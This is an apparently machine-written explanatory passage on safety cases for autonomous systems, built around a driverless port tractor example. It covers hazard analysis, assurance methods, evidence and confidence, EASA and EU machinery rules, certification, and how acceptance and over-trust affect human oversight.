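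| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The camera and laser together miss at most 1 person in 100,000 (**most uncertain**) | 3,000 track tests of each sensor with dummies, without a miss | Both sensors may miss the same people |
| The planning software stops the tractor before it reaches anything the sensors detect | A machine-checked proof | The proof assumes that the brakes perform as specified |
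| The brakes perform as specified | 300 emergency stops with a full load on wet concrete | Brakes wear between inspections |
| The tractor stops when visibility falls below 50 metres | Tests of the visibility sensor in fog | Low sun can blind the camera in clear air |

The first row is the weakest. The track tests show, with 95% confidence, that each sensor misses at most one person in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss at most one person in a million. If the laser instead misses 1% of the people the camera misses, the figure is one in 100,000, which only just meets the claim.

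The case therefore depends on that 1%, and the table contains no evidence for it. To show it directly, engineers would need about 300 tests in which the camera missed a person and the laser detected them. If the camera misses one person per 1,000 tests, that would take about 300,000 tests.

Engineers often draw a safety case in *Goal Structuring Notation*, which uses standard shapes for claims, context, assumptions and evidence, and arrows to connect them. A reviewer can quickly spot an unsupported claim in the diagram.

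### Finding the hazards first

The port's table has no row for a container falling off a trailer. A safety case can't cover a hazard nobody has thought of, so engineers look for hazards before they write the argument.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, analyzed a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly a "wingman" aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person. A safety filter would keep the wingman away from the lead and inside a geofence, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

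Their method, *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), comes from the engineer Nancy Leveson. It looks for dangerous interactions as well as broken parts:

1. **List the losses.** The team listed five: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the flight's goals. The last one matters for safety too, because pilots would have to fly again.
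2. **List the hazards that could lead to them.** There were six, such as flying too close to another aircraft, losing control and leaving the permitted airspace.
3. **Draw the control structure.** The drawing shows who or what sends each command, and what information comes back.
4. **Look for unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asked what would happen if it came when it shouldn't, failed to come, came too early or late, or lasted too long or too short a time.
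5. **Explain how each could happen, and write a requirement to prevent it.**

Some of the unsafe actions came from the safety filter itself:

| What the filter does | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a dangerous command | It gives a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots | Both must use the same units |
| Sends a command too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | The filter must finish within part of the slot |
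| Sends no safe command | Someone turns it off, then on again when the aircraft is already too close or outside the geofence | The display must check for this and warn the crew first |
| Steers into the lead's jet wash | The filter has no information about jet wash | The safety pilot must watch for it |

The units mistake would be serious because an aircraft commanded to fly at 500 feet per second, about 296 knots, would try to fly at 500 knots. A proof that the filter always calculates a safe speed would not reveal the mistake.

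The analysis also led the team to change the design. They realised that the crew might need to set a new geofence during the flight, so they added a check that the aircraft was far enough inside it to avoid crossing it. They could not show that their list was complete, and they describe the requirements as early work. Several requirements also rely on the safety pilot, so an aircraft with nobody on board would need something to replace the pilot.

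A safeguard can create new hazards, so engineers have to repeat the analysis each time they add a safeguard. In the port, a filter that brakes hard for a person might throw a badly secured container off the trailer. The case then needs a claim about how the port secures its containers.

### York's methods for vehicles and learned components

Researchers at the University of York have written two complementary methods, one for the whole autonomous system and one for a learned component inside it.

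*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method for whole systems. It splits the main claim into two claims, that the system is safe enough inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe enough outside it. The second is easy to neglect because developers don't intend the system to work outside that context. For the port, the second claim would cover a tractor caught by sudden fog and a tractor that a person is driving by hand.

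SACE's eight stages run from defining the context and finding hazardous scenarios to verifying the finished system. It also marks where the case needs an extra argument for confidence. For example, besides listing the hazards and dealing with each one, the developers must argue that the list is good enough.

SACE leaves out some things the port would need. It covers only work done before the system enters service, and it treats one system at a time, so it would not fully address twenty tractors calling the same operator. It also assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe".

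AMLAS, the method for learned components, has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a network that detects stop signs. The network must detect a sign in the correct place in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, and locate each sign to within 1.2 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames.

The developers then translate these requirements into a form that suits machine learning. In the example, the requirements become a score of at least 0.90 for *mean average precision*, a common measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The network must keep this score in different amounts of rain, fog, glare, darkness, sign damage and obstruction, whose listed values make 1,728 combinations.

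This translation is a weak point because a network could reach 0.90 by rarely reporting false signs while missing too many real ones. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the developers to justify the threshold by showing that a network meeting it also meets the original three requirements.

AMLAS takes a lot of work even for one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a learned pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

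### When the evidence doesn't match the claim

York researchers have adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) tried the adapted method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. One team developed the vehicle, and a separate team planned the final tests without showing the developers the plan.

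| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random tests | Verifiers' 500 random tests | Verifiers' 250 tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed every random test but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans. Without the separate team, the developers might have released the vehicle.

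The passing results are also weaker evidence than they look. The second requirement limits the time the vehicle spends in unsafe zones on each mission, but the test results are given as an average. If the vehicle spent no time there on half the missions and 32 steps on the other half, the average would be 16, yet half the missions would exceed the limit. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% could also reach the goal in 60.2% of 1,000 tests. It would have to succeed in about 62.5% of them to show, with 95% confidence, that its true rate is at least 60%.

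The verifiers also wrote the requirements as formulas and checked them against a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. As printed, the formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first one requires at least a 60% chance of a collision. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results fit the intended meaning. But a reviewer who checked only whether the model passed would not notice it.

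### Layers of defence and explicit doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a safety case should depend as little as possible on the agent's neural network, because engineers can't yet explain well enough how it works. They would therefore surround the network with simpler protective systems and base most of the argument on those. The alternative is to make the network itself trustworthy through careful training and testing. They accept that most real systems need some of both.

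Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Two layers that each fail once in 10,000 emergencies would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that no feasible test can establish independence at such low rates.

The port has the same problem with its camera and laser, and a fence could largely solve it. Suppose a fence and locked gates reduce how often people get in a tractor's way from once in 20 hours to once in 2,000, or 500 times in a million hours. If the sensors missed one person in 1,000, the port could then expect 0.5 collisions in a million hours. The 3,000 track tests already support that miss rate for either sensor alone, so the port would no longer have to show that the two sensors fail independently. It would still have to test with the people who might be inside the fence, such as a mechanic crouching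 beside a trailer.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing cases, Assurance 2.0, also requires a thorough search for defeaters. One way to search, according to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), is to write a *countercase*, which argues the opposite of the main claim. The port could ask a second team to argue that a tractor will hit someone within a year. That team might point out that heavy rain weakens both the camera and the laser.

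The port then has to respond to the doubt. It could show that both sensors still work in heavy rain, or reduce the danger by stopping work when it rains hard. If a small doubt remains, someone with the authority can accept it as a *residual risk*. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes clear that the case has failed if the doubt is serious and the port can do none of these things.

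Reviewers also need to see why the port dismissed a doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each doubt, including its possible impact, the reasons for raising or dismissing it, and the assumptions behind that judgement. If the port dismissed the rain problem because heavy rain was rare, it should reopen the problem in a wetter year.

### Keeping the case up to date

The port can easily check its assumption about people once the tractors are in service. If somebody gets in a tractor's way once in 20 hours, the fleet should record about 16 cases a day. If it records 64 instead, then without the fence the expected number of collisions with undetected people would be two in a million hours, twice the limit for all causes. The port could therefore learn that its case is wrong before anyone is hurt.

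Bloomfield and Rushby call such measurements *safety performance indicators*. In their example, a self-driving car should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong.

The port should decide beforehand what happens when an indicator crosses its threshold:

1. The shift supervisor slows the tractors or closes the affected roads at once.
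2. Engineers find every claim that depends on the failed assumption.
3. They correct the cause, or gather evidence that the tractors are safe without the assumption.
4. The safety manager reviews the revised case before loosening the limits again.

Software can help with the first two steps. Zheng and colleagues want a learned component to report "unknown" or "degraded" when one of its assumptions fails, so that the rest of the system does not treat its output as fact. They also want developers to keep numbered versions of the component's stated assumptions and guarantees, and to update them as the model, its training data and the evidence from operation change. *ACCESS* (2024) organises the whole engineering process around an evolving case, using an underwater vehicle as its example.

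Operating data can also strengthen a case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making a modest claim at first, such as no serious failure in the first year, and extending it as the fleet gains experience. If engineers already have good reason to believe that a system has no serious faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. The port's fleet drives 116,800 hours a year, so a first-year claim would need about 11,700 hours of failure-free testing, which twenty tractors could complete in 37 days.

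Koopman objects that the first users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start. The port's harder problem is justifying the prior belief about the camera network, especially after each retraining.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four common criticisms of assurance cases: they come with little guidance on how to argue well, encourage confirmation bias, depend on a good regulatory culture, and deal poorly with uncertainty.

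Confirmation bias is the most serious of these, because people who write a safety case set out to show that their system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

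The usual remedy is independent review. *Assurance 2.0* regards good outside reviewers as a strong defence, but notes that they typically review only occasionally, mostly near the end. By then the developers have spent their budget and a serious objection is expensive. Searching for defeaters throughout the project should find problems earlier. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the authors' personal bias among the doubts to consider. But a biased team can search badly, so at least some of the searchers should gain nothing from the system's approval.

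An assurance case can get a high confidence score even if its authors searched poorly for doubts. One measure counts how many of the listed defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, have been resolved. A careless team that lists five easy doubts and resolves them all scores 5 out of 5, while a careful team that resolves 36 out of 40 looks worse. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the measure also doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add.

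Probabilities can show how small doubts add up. If the port is 95% confident in each of its four smaller claims, and the doubts are independent, it can be about 81% confident that all four are true. But the 95% may be little more than a guess, and *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate such figures to make a case look rigorous. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) cites Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. If the port reports an overall figure, it would do better to report the weakest claim and the reason for doubting it as well.

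There is little direct evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents. The 2018 study gathered the views of practitioners and safety experts, which can show whether they find cases useful but not whether cases reduce injuries. A fair comparison is difficult because an industry that starts to require cases usually tightens its other rules too. Researchers also pay too little attention to the quality of the cases themselves. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), which covers the related cases written for security, found that the literature it reviewed notably lacked methods for checking them.

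The port can at least test its reviewers. It could put 20 known mistakes into a copy of the case, such as an average in place of a limit or two swapped codes in a formula. If the reviewers find only 12, their approval of the real case is weak evidence that it is sound.

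## Approval and public acceptance as the stakes rise

After the port finishes its safety case, other people still have to accept the tractor. An independent body may have to certify it, an insurer has to cover it, and dockers have to work beside it. Acceptance seems likely to depend more on assurance when an agent can do more harm and a person is less able to intervene.

An authority accepts a system by approving it, while other people accept it by being willing to use it or work near it. Regulators can write rules that make approval depend on evidence. They can't require people to trust a system, so only surveys and experiments can show whether evidence makes people more willing to accept it.

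### Matching the evidence to the danger

Regulators hold that a more dangerous system needs stronger evidence, a principle they call *proportionality*. In its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA says that assurance should match both the risk and how much people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently checks an AI tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification.

Suppose two airlines use the same software to look for cracks in photographs of engine parts. At the first airline, an inspector examines every part anyway, so a crack the software misses does little harm. At the second, the inspector examines only the parts the software picks out, so a missed crack stays in the engine. The second airline therefore needs much more evidence that the software works.

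European guidance for large aircraft also ties the permitted failure rate to the worst consequence. The last column applies the earlier rule for failure-free testing:

| Worst consequence of a failure | Highest permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major, such as much more work and possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
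| Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take one year to log the hours needed to show that major failures are rare enough, a century for hazardous failures, and 10,000 years for catastrophic ones. Conventional software meets the hazardous and catastrophic targets with the help of traceable requirements and design evidence, which a neural network mostly lacks. If a regulator only demanded more evidence as the danger rose, it would soon be asking for evidence that nobody can produce.

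### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into specifications for aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) or work with them (Level 2).

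EASA told Halldale that it would classify systems by their authority and then adjust the assurance requirements to their effect on safety. Low-risk uses could advance faster, while the most critical would face stronger safety measures and oversight. Among other things, applicants would have to:

- assess the risks, including hazards specific to AI, before they ask for authorisation
- define where and how the system will operate, and show that the training and test data represent those conditions
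- keep the training and test data independent and record where they came from
- choose measurable performance indicators, watch them in service and keep records of any deviations

The proposal also sets two limits that apply however much evidence a developer provides. It initially caps how critical an AI system's function may be, and it rules out learning in operation for safety-related systems. Developers would have to retrain offline and introduce each new version through a documented process. Given the hours in the table, a cap is less misleading than a requirement that looks achievable but isn't. The cap also makes the natural view incomplete, because EASA would not yet approve a learned system above a certain level of danger, however strong its assurance.

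The European Cockpit Association wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft equipment. It considers a system unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track how it reaches its decisions. It is fair to demand equal safety, but demanding the same kind of evidence would exclude most neural networks, since nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. EASA instead asks for explanations that suit the use, which is more practical but leaves much to the reviewer's judgement.

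None of this is binding yet. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

The June 2026 concept paper covers reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which the proposed rules do not. But EASA presents it as technical guidance and an exploration of the subject. Level 3 systems, which have the least human intervention, therefore have draft guidance but no proposed rules of their own.

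Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A approvals before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. Meanwhile, developers are offering more modest products. One of the ten finalists in a competition at EASA's September conference helps crews compare options in the cockpit, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides.

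### Keeping a machine within its task and space

The port's tractor falls under a different law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as factory robots and yard tractors, but not aircraft or ordinary road vehicles, which have their own laws.

One of its requirements almost defines the bounds of authority in law. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not make it "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". For the port, the movement space would be the yard with its one-metre margin, and the task would be moving trailers between the listed berths and stacks.

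Other requirements support this one:

- It must always be possible to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command.
- The machine must be able to record the data behind its software's safety decisions, and somebody must keep the data for a year.
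- A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover five years after each upload.

The records exist only so that a national authority can check the machine's conformity after a reasoned request. The rule gives no right of access to a researcher who wants to compare the safety of different tractors.

The requirement about task and space is also only as strict as the manufacturer's definition of them. A manufacturer that defined the movement space as "all paved ground" would make the rule easy to obey and nearly useless. An assessor could object to such a definition, because the regulation requires a risk assessment that covers foreseeable misuse and foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution.

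### Who has to assess the machine

The regulation sorts machines into three groups:

| Machine or component | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Not on the list of higher-risk products | The manufacturer |
| On the list, in the less strict part | The manufacturer, if it follows official standards that cover every relevant requirement, and otherwise an independent body |
| On the list, in the strictest part | Always an independent body |

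A European Parliament summary lists six categories in the strictest part, including vehicle lifts and safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The independent assessor is a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do this work.

When the European Commission revises the list, it has to consider how likely and severe the harm would be, how many people it could affect, whether they could avoid it and whether they would recover. A category with a serious risk goes into the strictest part if, for example, no suitable standards exist or the methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain. So the regulation requires more outside scrutiny when a machine could do more harm and also when that harm is hard to estimate. This is sensible, because a manufacturer is most likely to misjudge its own machine when the assessment methods are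 new.

The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions. If a network only plans the route, and a conventional laser scanner stops the tractor before it hits anyone, the network may not need an independent assessment. This design resembles the Simplex architecture and is often safer. But a manufacturer could be tempted to understate the network's role. The network performs a safety function if the safety case relies on it to slow the tractor near people.

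A more basic uncertainty is what "self-evolving" means. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation doesn't define the term and argues that it covers more than many technologists might assume. A narrow reading would cover only machines that learn in operation. Most learned safety components are locked models, so that reading would exclude most of the systems that have problems with traceability and unfamiliar conditions. The broader reading, which covers any safety function that depends on machine learning, fits the rule's purpose better.

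A European Union law in force since 27 July 2026 also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. The Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will apply through the Machinery Regulation instead, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to that regulation. For AI in other products, the AI Act's own rules will now start to apply on the same date, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

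The aim is to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments. The consumer organisation BEUC objects that the Commission's later acts could weaken existing safeguards (IAPP, *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*). Nobody can settle that dispute until the Commission writes the requirements. Meanwhile, assessors may have to spend up to a year and a half applying the Machinery Regulation's general requirements to learned components without official machinery standards for AI, although manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act.

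### A certificate for a driverless tractor

In December 2026 the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified a real machine much like the port's, a driverless terminal tractor that moves trailers around ports and logistics yards. Oxa, based in Oxford, makes its driving system. Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, reports that the tractor is the first machinery TÜV SÜD has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

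TÜV SÜD certified an earlier driverless tractor under the older Machinery Directive, according to Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025). The tractor's maker still needed approval from the Estonian Transport Administration before it could start driverless work at a port near Tallinn. Embotech also received a TÜV SÜD certificate for a tractor that works on gated sites, according to EVMagz.

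TÜV SÜD assessed how Oxa's tractor perceives its surroundings and avoids collisions, the safety architecture around its AI, and its protection against hacking and corrupted software. According to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026), such a certificate covers one specified configuration, and operators must still assess the risks at their own sites. Oxa will take legal responsibility as manufacturer for the whole vehicle, including the parts it did not design.

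If the port bought this tractor, the certificate could therefore replace some of the port's own work on sensors, software and brakes. It would not show how often people walk into the tractor's path, whether a crane driver might lower a container onto it, or what twenty tractors would do if they all called one operator. The port's safety case also needs a number, such as at most one missed person in 100,000, which certification alone does not provide. The port should ask Oxa for the test results behind the certificate and for the exact software version that TÜV SÜD assessed. It should also find out which updates would require a new assessment.

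The first of these tractors are going to Dubai, where the European rules don't apply. Business Quarter notes that independent certification gives operators and insurers evidence that the machine meets safety requirements. But Oxa needed the certificate to sell in Europe anyway, so the Dubai order doesn't show that the certificate persuaded the buyer.

### Roads and weapons

In Europe, a type of road vehicle needs approval before manufacturers can sell it. TÜV NORD's *Autonomous and connected driving* lists a European regulation on automated driving systems and United Nations rules that apply to connected and automated cars. Germany also requires approval of the area where a driverless vehicle will operate. In a presentation, TÜV SÜD (2025) distinguishes this approved operating area from the car's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the car can handle. For example, a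 car whose domain is urban traffic in central Europe might have approval to operate on only a single route.

People also still make some decisions. TÜV NORD's *Are things finally on the move* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that can overtake only by crossing a solid line, which it can't decide to do by itself.

The United States has traditionally let car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator intervenes mainly through investigations and recalls. States decide who may run a driverless service. This approach requires less evidence in advance but still lets an authority restrict a permission it has granted, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. It works best when authorities receive prompt and complete reports of what went wrong.

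Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because harming people can be their purpose. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Developers must test them in realistic conditions. A weapon must keep to the time and area its operator intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request further instructions.

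The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, such as human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Scrutiny therefore doesn't always rise with the stakes, since a dangerous agent might enter service with less of it because going without the agent seems more dangerous. The same reasoning applies less dramatically to other systems. Delaying Auto GCAS for ten more years of tests, for example, would have left pilots to crash in the meantime.

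### What aviation professionals accept

Approval rules don't show whether people who work with these systems find the evidence convincing. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) describes a survey in which EASA asked 231 aviation professionals to rate their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4.

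| Imagined use | Average of the three ratings |
|---|---|
| Assigning airlines to airport terminals | 4.88 |
| Working as a team with an air traffic controller | 4.71 |
| Assigning crew to flights using personal data | 4.56 |
| Starting a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing | 4.46 |
| Recognising speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
| Helping to decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly | 4.36 |
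| Monitoring a pilot's body to judge workload | 4.18 |
| Replacing a controller's role, with a risk of lost skills | Lowest of the eight, with 3.62 for comfort |

The top and bottom of the table fit the idea that people are more cautious when the stakes are higher, because replacing a controller affects safety far more than assigning terminals does. The middle fits less well, because respondents were more favourable to a system that takes over from the pilot during a landing than to one that only measures the pilot's workload.

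EASA sorted 2,395 comments from people who had rejected a use of AI. About 30% concerned the AI system itself, including its performance, and 28% concerned its effects on people. Another 11% were about data, and only 6% were specifically about threats to aviation safety. Monitoring a pilot's body drew the most comments of any use, many of them about privacy and threats to the pilot's career. Proving that the monitor measures workload accurately would not resolve those objections and might strengthen them.

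The headline result was that two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use, though the actual count was 171 of 231, or 74%. This sounds more hostile than it is, because each person was asked about eight uses. If each person had a 15% chance of rejecting each use, independently of the others, about 73% would reject at least one. In practice, a sceptical person will tend to reject several uses, so the average rejection rate was probably higher than 15%, but we can't tell how much higher from the headline figure.

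The survey's sample was also narrow. EASA recruited people through its own AI community and online, and accepted only those with a link to AI. More than three-quarters worked directly with AI, and 17% worked in regulation. Passengers, or pilots with no interest in AI, might answer differently. The survey closed in January 2024, almost two years before EASA proposed its rules, so it can't measure the response to them.

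In every case where EASA asked about regulation, at least 80% of respondents wanted it. One respondent suggested giving AI only tasks in which a failure would have little effect, and expecting failures to be common. EASA's cap on criticality is based on much the same reasoning.

### Whether evidence changes people's minds

The EASA survey recorded what people said they wanted, but it did not test whether better evidence would change their answers. Auto GCAS is a better case for studying how trust develops, because pilots have seen it save colleagues.

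For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during Auto-GCAS's early service. The pilots generally trusted the system but remained somewhat sceptical. Its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, helped to build their trust. They tended to blame faults on hardware rather than on the system's design.

The study supports the idea that a good record earns acceptance, but over time pilots also got used to the system, heard stories about it and found that it seldom interfered. Interviews with users can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the rescues. Most people also respond more strongly to a colleague's survival than to a table of results, so a pilot's trust after a rescue is not the same as trust based on the 1,670 test recoveries before the system entered service.

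Driverless cars show how weak the connection can be among the general public. The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks about a thousand US drivers how they feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle:

| Survey year | Drivers who said they were afraid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear was higher in 2025 than in 2022, although Waymo had by then driven tens of millions of miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This shows that good evidence can exist for years without reaching the people whose acceptance a company wants. Most people in the survey lived in places without driverless taxis and had probably never seen Waymo's figures. For that reason, and because the survey asked about self-driving vehicles in general, the result doesn't show that evidence has no effect.

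Before the tractors arrive, the port could test whether its dockers respond to the strength of evidence by randomly dividing them into three groups. The first would receive the results of 3,000 track tests, the second the results of only ten, and the third a description of the tractors with no results. If the first group became more willing to work near the tractors than the other two, the dockers would be responding to the strength of the evidence. If the first two groups became equally willing, any reassuring document would have worked, and their acceptance would be weak evidence that the tractors were safe.

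### Other reasons for acceptance and refusal

People may come to accept a machine as they get used to it, as they did with lifts without attendants. Familiarity probably helped Auto GCAS in this way. Yet most respondents to the EASA survey already worked with AI and still gave lukewarm ratings, so familiarity alone isn't enough. People who know a system well may even notice problems that a newcomer would miss.

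**Visible accidents.** A single shocking accident can outweigh millions of uneventful miles, though the effect is clearer in authorities' decisions than in AAA's surveys of public fear. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian in October 2023, and it barred Waymo from freeways after cars entered a closed road without hurting anyone. These decisions may have been rational, because one accident can expose a flaw that every car in the fleet shares. In the AAA surveys, the largest rise in fear came before the Cruise accident, and the next survey after it found slightly less fear, though the change was small enough to be chance.

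**Who benefits.** With Auto GCAS, the pilot who gives up control is the one whose life it may save. A pilot whose employer monitors their body gives up privacy, while the employer may benefit most. At the port, the owner saves on wages while the dockers take on a new physical risk and may lose their jobs. The dockers might still oppose the tractors even if better test results persuaded them that they wouldn't be hit.

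People have good reason to reject a machine if they will be blamed for its mistakes. When EASA asked who should be accountable when a person and an AI system work together, 39% chose the organisation that deploys the system and 6% chose the person who uses it. Oxa has accepted legal responsibility for its whole tractor. This could make customers more willing to buy the tractor without making it any safer.

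Some of these explanations are compatible with a role for assurance. When EASA asked its respondents to imagine an AI system replacing them in air traffic control, they expected to lose their skills and to be unable to take over if the technology failed. Air France flight 447 showed that this is a serious safety concern. Evidence that controllers could still handle traffic after six months of relying on the system would address it much better than more evidence that the system rarely fails. Developers may therefore gain more acceptance by finding out what people doubt than by adding to the evidence they already have.

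The evidence supports the natural view quite well for formal approval, with exceptions for caps and urgent needs. For acceptance by everyone else, it supports the weaker claim that assurance can remove one reason to refuse a machine. People may have other reasons to refuse, and some accept machines with hardly any evidence.

### When people accept too much

Public acceptance can be too high as well as too low, because people can trust a system more than the evidence justifies. EASA warns authorities about both over-trust and under-trust, and says that just putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

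Over-trust especially undermines proportionality, because regulators ask for less evidence when a person can catch the system's mistakes. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 99% of them, so that one gets through about every 100,000 hours. After months without trouble, the supervisor pays less attention and catches only 90%. Mistakes now get through once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often, although nobody has changed the software. Making the system more reliable can add to the problem, because the supervisor sees fewer mistakes and has less reason to watch for them.

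This happened in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US investigators found that the safety driver, who was there to intervene, had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had not done enough to monitor its drivers.

Auto GCAS shows milder signs of the same problem. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found in *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017) that novices trusted the system about as much as experienced pilots did, but showed more potential for complacency. Ho, Sadler and colleagues also found in their interviews that a display warning of an approaching recovery might change how pilots flew. A pilot who can see how close the system is to taking over could use the display to judge how low to fly, which would use up the safety margin the system was meant to add.

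Too little trust can also be fatal if pilots switch off a system that would have saved lives. The port needs its staff to rely on the tractors about as much as the evidence supports. It can measure this with a test of their decisions, but not with a satisfaction survey. In a simulator, the port could show each operator 100 requests from tractors, of which 10 would be dangerous to approve. An operator who approves 9 of the 10 dangerous requests trusts the tractors too much, and one who refuses 40 of the 90 safe requests trusts them too little.

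The port should repeat the test after six months, when the operators have got used to the tractors. If they then approve most of the dangerous requests, the port can no longer count the operators as a safeguard. It would have to retrain them, change their task, or produce the evidence it would need if nobody were supervising the tractors.
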